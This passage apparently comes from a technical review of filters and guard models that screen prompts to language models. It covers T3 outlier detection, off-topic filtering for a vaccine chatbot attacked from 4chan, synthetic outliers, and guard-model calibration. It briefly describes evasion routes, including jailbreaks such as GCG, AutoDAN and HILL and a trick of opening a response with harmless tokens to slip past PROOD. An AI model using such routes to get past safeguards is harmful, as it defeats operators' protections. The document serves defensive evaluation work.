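The safe prompts at 1, 2, 4 and 5 each have a neighbour at distance 1, so their balls have radius 1. The two at 12 and 15 are 3 apart, so their balls have radius 3. A new prompt at 9.5 is inside the region because it is 2.5 from the safe prompt at 12, which is less than that ball's radius. One at 6.5 is outside, even though it is only 1.5 from the safe prompt at 5, because that ball's radius is 1. Balls are larger where safe examples are sparse, which keeps unusual but legitimate prompts inside the region as long as the reference set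 has a few like them. It also means that a single mislabelled example in an empty area can make a large area count as safe.

T3 computes four features for each new prompt:

| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| *Precision* | 1 if the new prompt is inside any reference prompt's ball, otherwise 0 |
| *Density* | Number of reference balls that contain the new prompt, divided by k × the number of reference prompts |
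| *Recall* | Share of reference prompts inside the new prompt's own ball |
| *Coverage* | 1 if the new prompt's own ball contains any reference prompt, otherwise 0 |

In the drawing, the benign prompt B at 4.4 is inside two balls, so its *precision* is 1 and its *density* is 2/6. The attack X at 8 is in the gap and gets 0 for both.

The names *precision*, *recall*, *density* and *coverage* come from research on image generators, where they describe how well generated images match real ones. They are unrelated to a detector's precision or recall. The four features also overlap, since *precision* is 1 exactly when *density* is above 0, and *coverage* is 1 exactly when *recall* is above 0.

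To learn what these features look like for safe prompts, T3 splits its safe data in half, using one half as the reference set and treating the other as new prompts. With three encoders, each prompt has 12 features. T3 then models the safe prompts' features with either a Gaussian mixture of 1 to 64 components or a one-class SVM with ν between 0.01 and 0.5. A prompt gets a high outlier score if its 12 features are improbable under the fitted model.

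### When prompts arrive one at a time

A new prompt's own ball reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts in the *test batch*. *Recall* and *coverage* therefore depend on which prompts T3 happens to score together. The same invented example shows how much:

| Prompt to score | Others in the batch | Radius of its ball | *Recall* | *Coverage* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack at 8 | A similar attack at 8.2, a benign prompt at 1.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
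| Attack at 8 | Benign prompts at 1.5 and 13.5 | 5.5 | 3/6 | 1 |
| Benign prompt at 4.4 | A near-copy at 4.5, a benign prompt at 13.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack at 8 | None | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |

When similar attacks arrive together, their balls are small and contain no safe reference prompts, so both features reveal them. But an attack surrounded by benign prompts has a large ball and looks safe, and two users who send nearly the same harmless question can look like attackers.

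If everything else in the batch is ordinary traffic, these two features contain no information about whether a single prompt is an attack. Suppose the batch has n prompts and ordinary traffic resembles the reference set. Then the distances from the attack to a reference prompt and to the other n − 1 prompts in the batch all come from the same distribution. The reference prompt is equally likely to have any rank among these n by distance, so the chance that it falls inside the attack's ball is k/n, wherever the attack lies. Ganguly and colleagues use this symmetry to show that safe prompts have an average *recall* of k/n, but the same reasoning applies when the scored prompt is an attack.

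Their proofs that *coverage* can reveal a shift also concern large batches. If a whole batch is harmful, average *coverage* approaches

1 − E[exp(−λk × r(y))]

where r(y) is the safe density divided by the harmful density at prompt y, and λ is the ratio of reference prompts to test prompts. Take λ = k = 1, and suppose r is 0.5 for half of the harmful prompts and 1.5 for the other half. Average *coverage* is then 59%, compared with 63% for a safe batch. A thousand prompts would probably reveal this difference, but a single one reveals almost nothing.

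The paper's experiments confirm that T3 relies heavily on the batch. At a threshold that passes 95% of safe prompts, T3 with all four features missed between 0.1% and 1.6% of harmful texts on four test sets. With only *precision* and *density*, the two features that can be computed for a single prompt, it missed between 21% and 35%. AUROC remained between 0.95 and 0.97, so a single-prompt version could still be useful, but it would be much weaker than the detector in the headline results.

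In their earlier work on images, Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that *recall* and *coverage* compare two whole samples. They argue that this is usually not a problem in production, because the data to be checked mix normal and abnormal cases. This argument holds for a benchmark in which a quarter of the prompts are attacks, but much less so for a service where one in a thousand is.

Batch size also affects T3's scores. Ganguly and colleagues ran T3 inside vLLM, a program that serves language models, and checked text in batches of 32 while a small model was generating it. This slowed generation by 1.5% to 6%. They had fitted T3 on 1,000 safe prompts, split into two halves of 500. By the k/n formula, safe texts in a batch of 32 would have an average *recall* about 16 times higher than in fitting, so T3 would need a correction for batch size to keep its false-positive rate stable.

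### Results on toxic text and plain requests

Ganguly and colleagues report T3's error rates as FPR@95, which they define in the usual way. But their figures are almost certainly the share of harmful prompts that a detector misses when it passes 95% of safe ones. On a test with 46 harmful and 250 safe prompts, the figure is 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46 but not a whole number out of 250. On another with 600 harmful and 1,500 safe prompts, it is 22.17%, or 133 out of 600.

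T3's best results are on toxic comments and hate speech. These are the miss rates of T3 with a one-class SVM, two guard models, and Perspective API, a commercial service that scores comments for toxicity:

| Benchmark | T3 | DuoGuard | PolyGuard | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2.0% | 75.2% | 53.2% | 51.7% |
| Davidson | 3.5% | 61.7% | 22.2% | 10.7% |
| HatEval | 4.1% | 81.2% | 25.9% | 40.7% |
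| RealToxicityPrompts | 16.7% | 91.1% | 53.8% | 51.1% |
| CivilComments | 17.2% | 67.4% | 54.5% | 14.1% |
| HASOC | 18.6% | 82.3% | 52.1% | 40.6% |

Trust The Typical reports that T3 achieved a 37-fold improvement over the best alternative on OffensEval, but that figure compares T3 with DuoGuard. Perspective API did better than DuoGuard, so the improvement over the best alternative is about 26-fold. On CivilComments, Perspective API beat T3.

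Results are mixed on requests for harmful help. For each measure, the next table gives the range for T3's two versions and the best result from any guard model or commercial service. The best guard model or service may differ between measures.

| Benchmark | T3's AUROC | Best classifier's AUROC | T3's miss rate | Best classifier's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.96–0.97 | 0.89 | 16–17% | 67% |
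| JailbreakBench | 0.76–0.86 | 0.84 | 45–54% | 67% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.76–0.83 | 0.88 | 59–68% | 78% |
| HarmBench | 0.76–0.81 | 0.89 | 59–67% | 36% |
| BeaverTails | 0.61–0.73 | 0.85 | 78–88% | 73% |
| XSTest | 0.58–0.68 | 0.84 | 81–88% | 74% |

Classifiers have the higher AUROC on four of the six datasets, as one would expect if many plainly worded harmful requests lie among safe prompts. Outside AdvBench, though, every detector of either kind missed at least 36% of harmful prompts, so the classifiers' advantage does not make them reliable at this threshold.

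T3 does surprisingly well on AdvBench, given that AdvBench's requests were more typical than safe prompts by Mahalanobis distance. The batch features may explain this result. Many AdvBench requests are short commands with similar wording, so they probably lie close together and have small balls around them. If so, T3 would lose much of this advantage when such a request arrives among ordinary traffic.

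### Guard models that answer only yes or no

Some of the guard models' worst results come from the way the paper scores them. Llama Guard 3-1B, a small guard model from Meta, normally answers "safe" or "unsafe". Ganguly and colleagues converted these answers to a few fixed scores, which leaves almost no choice of threshold. If such a model flags 8% of safe prompts, it can pass 95% of them only by passing every prompt, including the harmful ones, which makes the miss rate 100%. Llama Guard had a miss rate of 100% on all 12 benchmarks in the two tables above.

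They also tested a version that uses the probabilities the model gives to the two answers:

p(safe) = exp(ℓ_safe) / (exp(ℓ_safe) + exp(ℓ_unsafe))

where the ℓ values are log-probabilities. The model is the same, but its score now varies continuously. Its miss rate fell from 100% to 70% on OffensEval and from 100% to 36% on HarmBench, where it beat both versions of T3.

On OR-Bench, which tests whether filters wrongly refuse harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the yes-or-no version of Llama Guard missed 14.8% of harmful prompts, against 22.2% for T3 with a Gaussian mixture and 25.2% for T3 with a one-class SVM. These rates are not directly comparable, because Llama Guard exceeded the 5% limit on false positives. The AUROC of a detector with only two outputs is the average of the share of safe prompts it passes and the share of harmful prompts it catches. Llama Guard's AUROC was 0.8905 and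 it caught 85.2% of harmful prompts, so it must have passed 92.9% of safe ones and flagged 7.1%. T3 would also have missed fewer harmful prompts if it had been allowed to flag 7.1% of safe ones.

T3 had its own advantage in this test. Ganguly and colleagues fitted it on 3,500 of OR-Bench's safe prompts, while Llama Guard received no examples from the benchmark. They suggest that Llama Guard did well because it was overfitted to OR-Bench, but give no direct evidence. An unmodified guard model seems to have performed about as well as an outlier detector fitted to the benchmark.

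### Harm or source?

In most of these tests, the safe prompts come from instruction datasets and the harmful ones from other sources. OffensEval, for example, consists of social media posts, so T3 could do well just by separating posts from requests to an assistant. Learned classifiers can also exploit differences between datasets, but T3 relies on such differences more directly because it flags any prompt that is unlike the safe ones.

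Forte used these features to separate MRI scans from two research collections, and its one-class SVM version reached an AUROC of 1.000 in three comparisons. Ganguly and colleagues presented this as a way to find differences between datasets that people cannot easily see. In a prompt filter, the same sensitivity to source could cause false alarms. However, Forte does not always recognise the source, and it reached an AUROC of only 0.59 on ImageNet-V2, a re-collection of the photo dataset ImageNet that closely follows the original procedure.

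A good control would be harmless text from the same source as the harmful text, such as inoffensive posts from OffensEval. If T3 flagged most of those too, it would be detecting social media posts. Several of the most impressive results in the paper by Ganguly and colleagues lack such a control:

- T3 missed about 0.5% of policy violations concerning human resources and 0.9% of those concerning code. The safe prompts were general instructions, so T3 may partly have detected the topic.
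- On toxic prompts in 14 languages, T3's AUROC stayed between 0.977 and 0.982, while DuoGuard's ranged from 0.825 in Russian to 0.993 in French. The paper concludes that harmful content has a signature that does not depend on language. If the safe data were all in English, as the paper states, T3 could have flagged Russian prompts for being in Russian. This would not explain its AUROC of 0.980 in English, but DuoGuard did better there, at 0.989.
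- On WildGuardMix, a mixture of ordinary and adversarial prompts, the test counts a prompt as harmful if its label says either "harmful" or "adversarial". A harmless prompt in the style of a jailbreak therefore counts as an attack. This favours outlier scores and penalises any classifier that correctly recognises the prompt as harmless.

The main text names three sources for the safe data and says that none of the examples are toxic. The appendix adds a fourth, Anthropic's hh-rlhf, which the paper elsewhere describes as containing "extensive toxic content". If this dataset supplied a quarter of the safe prompts, a guard model that flagged its profanity would have had those flags counted as false positives. T3 had learned from similar examples that such text was normal.

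Ganguly and colleagues ran one test in which both classes came from hh-rlhf, a dataset of response pairs in which annotators marked the response they preferred. With preferred responses treated as safe and rejected ones as harmful, T3 and every other detector had an AUROC of about 0.5. This is weak evidence against T3, since a rejected response need not be harmful and many pairs differ by only a few words. OR-Bench is a better test because its safe and harmful prompts come from the same benchmark. T3's AUROC there was 0.91 to 0.93, so it can detect more than a difference between datasets, at least when its reference set closely matches the traffic.

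T3 also caught 44 of 46 prompts from HILL, an attack that rewrites harmful requests as a student's questions. With so few prompts, the true miss rate could be as high as 15%. The safe prompts all came from one dataset, Dolly, so differences in style may again have helped T3.

### Sensitivity to the encoder

T3's results seem to depend heavily on the choice of encoder. When Ganguly and colleagues repeated the toxicity tests with larger embedding models (4 billion and 8 billion parameters), T3's miss rate on OffensEval rose from about 2% to between 28% and 41%. It still beat the other outlier methods, most of which missed over 90%. They conclude that T3's advantage comes from its method, not its encoders. That may be true of its advantage over those methods, but an operator who changes encoders would still have to measure T3's error rate again.

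The other outlier methods are also weak baselines. Researchers designed most of them for image classifiers, and Ganguly and colleagues had to train an extra classifier on artificial data to make many of them work on text. Several had AUROCs well below 0.5, so they would have done better with their scores reversed.

Ganguly and colleagues published T3 at ICLR 2026. As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication or detailed criticism of it.

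## Assistants with a narrow job: filtering off-topic questions

Many of the false alarms in the previous sections come from prompts that are unusual but harmless. For an assistant with a narrow job, some of these alarms would be correct. The operator of a bank's help assistant wants to block anything unlike the intended use, whether it is a request for a poem or for malware. The reference set for such an assistant is also much narrower than the general safe prompts that T3 learns from, which should make outliers easier to detect.

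Off-topic questions are easier to filter when they are further from the assistant's domain. *OffTopicEval* (2025), which studies language models that answer questions outside their assigned domain, separates out-of-domain questions on a related subject from those with no meaningful connection to the domain. A chatbot about vaccines should have little trouble recognising that a question about chess is off-topic, but a hostile remark about vaccines is harder to recognise.

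### A filter built from document embeddings

Many narrow assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A retriever finds the entries in a fixed collection whose embeddings are closest to the question's, and a language model writes an answer from them. *Simple Methods Defend RAG Systems Well Against Real-World Attacks* (Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tests filters for such assistants. Its main case is a COVID-19 vaccine chatbot that users of the message board 4chan had attacked with hostile messages.

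The filters start with principal component analysis (PCA) of the document embeddings. PCA finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues kept the first 200 of these components and chose m of them, taking either those with the most variance or those on which on-topic and off-topic training queries differed most in a t-test. A question's embedding e then becomes a list of m numbers:

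e′ = e × PCₘᵀ

where the rows of PCₘ are the chosen components.

PCA keeps the directions along which the documents vary most, which may not be the ones that separate them from other text. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for whether a text concerns doses or side effects and one for how medical it is. Vaccine documents range from −1 to 1 on the first number and all score about 0.9 on the second. The first principal component is then the doses-or-side-effects direction. A chess question at (0.2, 0.1) projects to 0.2 on this component, well within the documents' range. The t-test cannot recover the useful direction if PCA has already dropped it.

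Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared six simple detectors on the reduced embeddings. Three of them draw a ball, cube or box around the new question and take a majority vote of the labelled training queries inside, rejecting the question if there are none. The others are logistic regression, a Gaussian mixture model and an ordinary SVM, which separates two labelled classes. All six are learned classifiers because they learn from labelled off-topic queries, and only the rule that rejects a question with no training queries nearby works like an outlier score.

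### Other subjects and real attackers

The detectors did well when the off-topic queries came from other subjects. Across 16 subject areas, with equal numbers of on-topic and off-topic queries, the SVM and logistic regression averaged 95% accuracy, the Gaussian mixture 92% and the neighbourhood rules 88% to 91%. The neighbourhood rules needed only 4 to 7 components on average, against about 140 for the SVM. These figures are for the highest-variance components. Choosing components by t-test instead made little difference to the SVM.

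Hostile queries were much harder to filter. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used the 4chan messages and 560 short attacks they generated with GPT-4o. Some of the generated attacks were unrelated to vaccines ("Are some religions false?"), but others were about them ("Do COVID vaccines install microchips?"). The table gives results for the vaccine chatbot's SVM, counting every 4chan message as off-topic.

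| Off-topic queries in training | Accuracy on vaccine questions mixed with the same kind of off-topic query | GPT-4o's attacks caught | 4chan messages caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other subjects | 98.5% | 62% | 74% |
| GPT-4o's attacks | 90.3% | – | 80% |
| 4chan messages | 70.9% | 65% | – |

A filter that almost never confused vaccines with other subjects missed more than a third of GPT-4o's attacks. Even training on 4chan messages gave only 71% accuracy on new 4chan messages mixed with vaccine questions, probably because many of the attacks were also about vaccines.

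The most realistic test used 201 4chan messages, which the researchers labelled by hand because some were legitimate questions. After training on GPT-4o's attacks, logistic regression, the SVM and the Gaussian mixture were right 58% to 61% of the time. Two neighbourhood rules found no neighbours for any message and rejected all 201, which made them right 76.6% of the time because 154 of the messages were off-topic. Only one detector in the test did better than rejecting everything, and only by a single message, so these results give little support to the claim in the paper's title.

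### Language models as judges

An operator can instead ask a language model whether each question is on-topic. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared their detectors with GPT-4o on 150 vaccine questions and 150 random 4chan messages. They had GPT-4o reword the vaccine questions to share as few words as possible with the originals. They trained the detectors on the original questions and on attacks generated by GPT-4o, and included both lists in the prompt when GPT-4o acted as the judge.

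| Filter | Vaccine questions wrongly rejected (of 150) | 4chan messages caught (of 150) | Correct (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 16 | 48 | 182 |
| SVM | 43 | 57 | 164 |
| Ball-shaped neighbourhood | 77 | 98 | 171 |
| GPT-4o, main prompt | 24 | 89 | 215 |
| GPT-4o, alternative prompt | 13 | 73 | 210 |
| GPT-4o, main prompt, majority of five runs | 18 | 84 | 216 |

With the alternative prompt, GPT-4o rejected fewer vaccine questions than the Gaussian mixture and caught 50% more attacks, so the table does not support the paper's description of the two as comparable. GPT-4o was released in 2024, and a current model might do even better.

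The ball-shaped neighbourhood rejected more than half of the reworded vaccine questions, although it had been 94% accurate in an earlier test after training on the same kinds of query. Its earlier accuracy seems to have depended on new questions being worded like old ones.

Some of the missed 4chan messages were legitimate. If the 150 messages resembled the hand-labelled sample, about 35 of them were legitimate. Human raters also found the chatbot's answers more relevant for messages that the Gaussian mixture passed (an average of 4.5 out of 5) than for those it caught (4.0).

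Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues say that their detectors cost less and respond faster than GPT-4o, but give no measurements. The claim is plausible, since a detector only has to embed the question and do a small calculation, whereas the GPT-4o judge's prompt contained about a thousand example queries. A filter that shares the retriever's encoder would not need to embed the question again, although this study used different encoders.

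The paper also concludes that a model's own guardrails cannot replace an external filter, because the chatbot answered 297 of the 300 queries. That result is weak evidence, since the system prompt told the model to play a character who never refuses a request.

### Outlier exposure

An operator usually has plenty of on-topic questions but few examples of the off-topic ones users will send. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) proposed substituting other texts that are easy to collect and clearly off-topic as training examples.

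Their method starts with a classifier that sorts familiar inputs into k classes, such as newsgroup posts by topic. The outlier score is the negative of its highest class probability, so an input that the classifier is unsure about gets a high score. Ordinary classifiers are often confident about unfamiliar inputs too. Outlier exposure corrects this by fine-tuning the classifier to minimise the average of

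−log f_y(x) + λ × H(U; f(x′))

H(U; f(x′)) = −(1/k) × Σ log f_c(x′)

where x is a familiar text with correct class y, x′ is a stand-in, f_c is the probability given to class c, and U is the uniform distribution over the k classes. The weight λ was 1 in the text experiments. The first term rewards correct answers on familiar texts. The second is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. With four classes, H is 1.39 if each gets 25%, but 3.46 if one gets 97% and the others 1% each.

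Hendrycks and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia as stand-ins for outliers and tested on other kinds of text. At the threshold that caught 90% of outliers, the false-positive rate fell from 42% to 5% for newsgroup posts, from 44% to 1% for short factual questions, and from 75% to 27% for film reviews.

The choice of stand-in outliers affected the results. When Hendrycks and colleagues used familiar images distorted with noise, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting new outliers. More varied stand-ins helped, as did editing the Wikipedia text to look more like the familiar data. Without that editing, the classifier could learn easy cues that separated the two training sets but were of little use on new outliers. Images from a generative network worked much worse than real ones.

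### Outliers written by a language model

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 70B to write realistic synthetic outliers. For outliers from a distant domain, such as mathematics, the model first wrote a few examples, then used them as a pattern for more. For outliers close to the familiar data, the prompt included familiar texts as a guide to style. After removing invalid and repetitive outputs, Abbas and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B to sort texts into three classes: acceptable, harmful and out-of-distribution.

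A harmful text could therefore be familiar. In one set of tests, the familiar data were toxic and non-toxic comments from news sites (Civil Comments). In the other, they were BeaverTails exchanges that were either safe or about non-violent unethical behaviour.

Abbas and colleagues report FPR95, which, as with T3, is the miss rate at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar texts. The table compares their detector with the best of four scores based on an ordinary classifier's outputs, and with the same kind of detector trained on real outliers.

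| Familiar data | Outliers | Best score without outlier training | Synthetic outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | School maths | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Civil Comments | Python problems | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| Civil Comments | Film reviews | 62% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Civil Comments | Statements about minorities | 84% | 13% | 5% |
| BeaverTails | School maths | 24% | 0% | 0.2% |
| BeaverTails | Python problems | 35% | 0% | 0% |
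| BeaverTails | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 90% | 56% | 22% |
| BeaverTails | Discrimination and offensive language | 92% | 66% | 51% |

Training on synthetic outliers worked better than the untrained scores in every row, but those scores were weak baselines. They all use the outputs of a two-class classifier, and none uses Mahalanobis distance, which separated different datasets so well in the tests by Liu and colleagues. The detector missed more than half of the outliers in the last two rows, which are closest to the problem of a prompt filter because the familiar data and the outliers both include harmful exchanges and differ mainly in subject.

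Abbas and colleagues say their method needs no real outliers, but their prompts described the kind of outlier that would appear in the test. Before testing on school maths, for example, they asked Llama for mathematical word problems with names and numbers. The zeros in the table therefore apply to an operator who already knows what kind of outlier to expect.

### When the stand-ins miss the real outliers

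Training on stand-ins lies between the two approaches. Let p(x) be the density of familiar prompts and q(x) the density of the stand-ins. A well-trained classifier ranks prompts by

q(x) / p(x)

This is the likelihood ratio from the first section, with stand-ins in place of harmful prompts. Stand-ins let the builder choose a more realistic q than the uniform one implicit in an outlier score, but a poor choice can be worse than a uniform q. Suppose that for some type of off-topic prompt, p is 0.001 and q is 0.0001. The prompt stands out with an outlier score of 1,000, but the ratio is only 0.1, so a classifier trained on the stand-ins would accept it as on-topic.

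Abbas and colleagues observed a failure of this kind in one experiment. When their only synthetic outliers were statements about minorities, the detector's miss rate on school maths was 41 percentage points higher than that of a detector trained on real statements of the same kind. Adding synthetic maths problems reduced the gap to 0.1 points. The detector then also caught Python problems at the chosen threshold, although it had not trained on any. A detector trained on synthetic outliers can therefore generalise to a neighbouring domain, but an operator cannot assume it will generalise to a distant one.

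The stand-ins can also differ from real outliers in style. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) tried to prevent this in a filter for a financial chatbot at JPMorgan Chase. One language model wrote off-topic queries, and a second compared each with a real query, guessed which was synthetic and explained why. A third step used the explanations to revise the first model's prompt. The team trained a small model on 250 real on-topic queries and 250 synthetic off-topic ones, then tested it on 200 real queries, 46 of them off-topic.

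The filter's macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, was 0.66. It was 0.45 when the training queries came from a single pass through the writer, so the revisions helped considerably. GPT-4o beat a small trained filter on the vaccine questions, but here a prompted GPT-5.2 scored only 0.45. The filter's accuracy was 76%, though, and passing every query would have given 77%. Its accuracy and macro F1 together imply that it caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic queries and wrongly flagged about 24 of the 154 others.

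All the real training queries were on-topic and all the synthetic ones were off-topic, so a model could do well in training just by recognising machine-written text. The vaccine filters had the same problem, which may help explain why the SVM's accuracy was 90% on GPT-4o's attacks and about 60% on real 4chan messages.

A language model could write the on-topic prompts as well, which would avoid this cue. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) uses this approach for many different system prompts, an operator's standing instructions to an assistant. The classifier takes both the system prompt and the user's prompt as input, so one classifier could serve several assistants.

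Another approach is to alter benign inputs. *SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes stand-ins for harmful image-and-text prompts by mismatching the image and text, inserting a harmful concept, or adding a manipulative template. This requires no labelled attacks, but the builder must still decide which changes resemble an attack and supply a list of harmful concepts.

### Scoring the prompt with its response

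Some prompts are ambiguous until the model starts to answer. A question about how to "kill a child" may be about violence or a computer process, and the first words of the response often show which. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) scores the prompt and response together, as some production classifiers do.

PROOD works with a label such as "harmful or illegal". Llama 3 writes 200 prompts that match the label and 200 that do not, and then answers them. The detector joins each prompt's embedding P to its response's embedding R to form Z, and fits one Gaussian to each group. The score for a new pair is

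Λ(Z) = log( p_match(Z) / p_other(Z) )

A full covariance matrix would again have far too many entries to estimate from 200 examples. If each embedding has d numbers, PROOD keeps only the 2d variances and the d covariances between matching positions in P and R. A version with the full matrix had an F1 score of zero on all three benchmarks.

PROOD scored an F1 of 0.934 on AdvBench requests with junk text added, compared with 0.871 for COOD, an earlier detector that read only the prompt. On questions that a model cannot answer without external tools, PROOD scored 0.987 and COOD scored 0.943. PROOD's lead over the best alternative was smaller on OR-Bench, where it scored 0.927 and GPT-4 scored 0.911.

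Tint did not test a version of PROOD that reads only the prompt, so some of these gains may not come from reading the response. Llama 3 probably refused many of the synthetic harmful prompts, so PROOD may partly detect refusals. If so, it would be least reliable when a jailbreak succeeds. Some of the figures for the other detectors also cannot be right. Tint reports an AUROC of 0.821 and an FPR@95 of 7.8% for COOD on AdvBench, but a detector that catches 95% of attacks at that false-positive rate must have an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.922, or about 0.88.

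Waiting for a response also has drawbacks. PROOD updates its score after each response token and stops once the probability of a match rises above 99% or falls below 1%. If neither happens within 20 tokens, it lets the prompt through. At 50 tokens per second, this would delay the visible answer by up to 0.4 seconds, plus the time to compute the scores. The system can keep the tokens if it accepts the prompt, so only rejected prompts waste generated tokens. But the protected model has to start answering every harmful request, and an attacker could try to make it begin with 20 harmless tokens. Each label also needs its own pair of Gaussians, so the ten categories in OR-Bench required 4,000 synthetic prompts and responses.

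## Guard models and how far their confidence can be trusted

Each filter in the previous section learns what one assistant is for, whereas a guard model learns a general policy on harmful content and can therefore screen prompts for many assistants. A guard model can also output a confidence score with its verdict.

### From language model to classifier

Many later guards follow the design of Meta's Llama Guard. To create its dataset, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) took opening prompts from an Anthropic dataset about harmlessness and had a Llama model answer them, sometimes complying and sometimes refusing. Meta's red team, which tests the company's models by attacking them, labelled 13,997 prompts and their responses as safe or unsafe, and sorted the unsafe ones into six categories. About half the prompts were safe. Of the rest, 3,915 concerned criminal planning and only 89 concerned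 suicide or self-harm. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on three-quarters of this data.

Each training example contains an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, a numbered list of prohibited categories, the conversation, and the required answer format. The correct answer starts with "safe" or "unsafe", and in unsafe cases the next line lists the violated categories. Fine-tuning makes this answer more probable, just as ordinary training makes the next word of a document more probable. In some examples, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated categories from the list and changed the label to "safe". This taught the model to apply whatever list it receives, so an operator can edit the policy without retraining.

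A language model computes a number called a logit for every token it could produce next. Llama Guard's continuous score, which the T3 tests also used, depends only on the logits z of the two possible verdicts:

p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

where d = z_unsafe − z_safe. If the logits are 2.0 for "safe" and 0.6 for "unsafe", d is −1.4 and p(unsafe) is about 0.20. The model would normally answer "safe", but an operator with a threshold of 0.15 would flag the prompt.

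Without the logits, an operator has only the verdict, which fixes both error rates. In the OR-Bench test of T3, the yes-or-no version of Llama Guard caught 85.2% of harmful prompts and flagged about 7.1% of safe ones. To meet a 1% limit on false positives, an operator would have to ignore six out of seven flags at random, which would reduce the share of harmful prompts caught to about 12%. With a graded score, the operator could instead keep the flags with the highest scores.

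Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which can make the graded score less useful. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as a safety classifier. Reasoning improved its overall accuracy but lowered its detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate from 40.0% to 13.8%. In one example, a Llama model's p(unsafe) for a harmless input rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. Reasoning gave many mistakes scores as extreme as those of correct verdicts, which makes the two hard to separate. Extreme scores would otherwise be usable, since a threshold can lie between 0.999 and 0.9999. Asking models to state their confidence worked even worse, and on several datasets it caught nothing at a 1% false-positive rate.

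*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found the same problem in a reasoning guard for text and images. 99.8% of the guard's scores were almost exactly 0 or 1, and at a 1% false-positive rate the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between a guard's confidence and its accuracy. Confidence here means the probability of the chosen verdict, so a prompt with a p(unsafe) of 0.20 gets the verdict "safe" with 80% confidence. To compute ECE, one sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence and takes a weighted average:

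ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. Here is an invented example with 100 verdicts:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 60% | 11 (55%) | 5 points | 0.20 × 5 = 1 |
| 70–90% | 30 | 80% | 21 (70%) | 10 points | 0.30 × 10 = 3 |
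| 90–100% | 50 | 98% | 42 (84%) | 14 points | 0.50 × 14 = 7 |

The ECE is 11%, and most of it comes from the verdicts in which the guard was most confident.

Expected calibration error (ECE) does not distinguish false alarms from misses, and it does not measure how well a guard ranks harmful prompts above safe ones. On a test set that is half harmful, a guard that labeled every prompt safe with 50% confidence would have an ECE of zero but catch no harmful prompts.

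### Nine guards on twelve benchmarks

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad study of guard models' calibration. It evaluated nine open guards on 12 benchmarks, and every guard had an average expected calibration error (ECE) above 10%. On the seven ordinary prompt benchmarks, the averages ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. On WildGuardMix, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%. Llama Guard 3's mistakes there were mainly missed harmful prompts. It passed 35% of harmful prompts and flagged 4% of safe ones.

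Six of the guards can classify prompts, and Liu and colleagues also tested these on jailbreaks from HarmBench, including GCG and AutoDAN. The table shows their ECE. The last two columns show it after recalibration, using methods explained in the next part.

| Guard | Average of seven ordinary benchmarks | HarmBench, plain requests | HarmBench, jailbreaks | Jailbreaks, temperature scaling | Jailbreaks, contextual calibration |
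|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 68.1% | 69.3% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 30.3% | 59.6% | 57.6% | 35.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 8.8% | 46.2% | 44.5% | 36.3% |
| Aegis Guard (defensive) | 22.7% | 50.5% | 40.4% | 40.8% | 54.5% |
| Aegis Guard (permissive) | 22.0% | 59.4% | 54.4% | 51.9% | 52.5% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 6.3% | 34.9% | 34.3% | 26.2% |

Jailbreaks worsened calibration most in the three guards that were best calibrated on plain requests. The two Aegis guards were already badly calibrated on plain requests and were slightly better calibrated on jailbreaks, although the two HarmBench columns use different requests. Length does not seem to explain the poor calibration on jailbreaks, since ECE was also high for short ones.

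WildGuard's ECE of 34.9% is surprising, because its F1 score on the jailbreaks was 92.8%. Overconfidence cannot add more to ECE than the share of verdicts that are wrong. If every jailbreak in the set counts as harmful, WildGuard missed about 13% of them, given that F1 score. More than 20 points of its ECE would then have to come from correct verdicts that it gave with too little confidence.

### Temperature scaling and contextual calibration

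Temperature scaling divides the difference between the logits by a constant T:

p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

Setting T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. With T = 2, a prompt that scored 0.98 (d = 4) scores 0.88, and one that scored 0.73 (d = 1) scores 0.62. The order of the prompts stays the same, so temperature scaling cannot improve AUROC or the detection rate at a given false-positive rate. It also does not change any verdict at a cutoff of 0.5, because d = 0 gives a score of 0.5 at every temperature.

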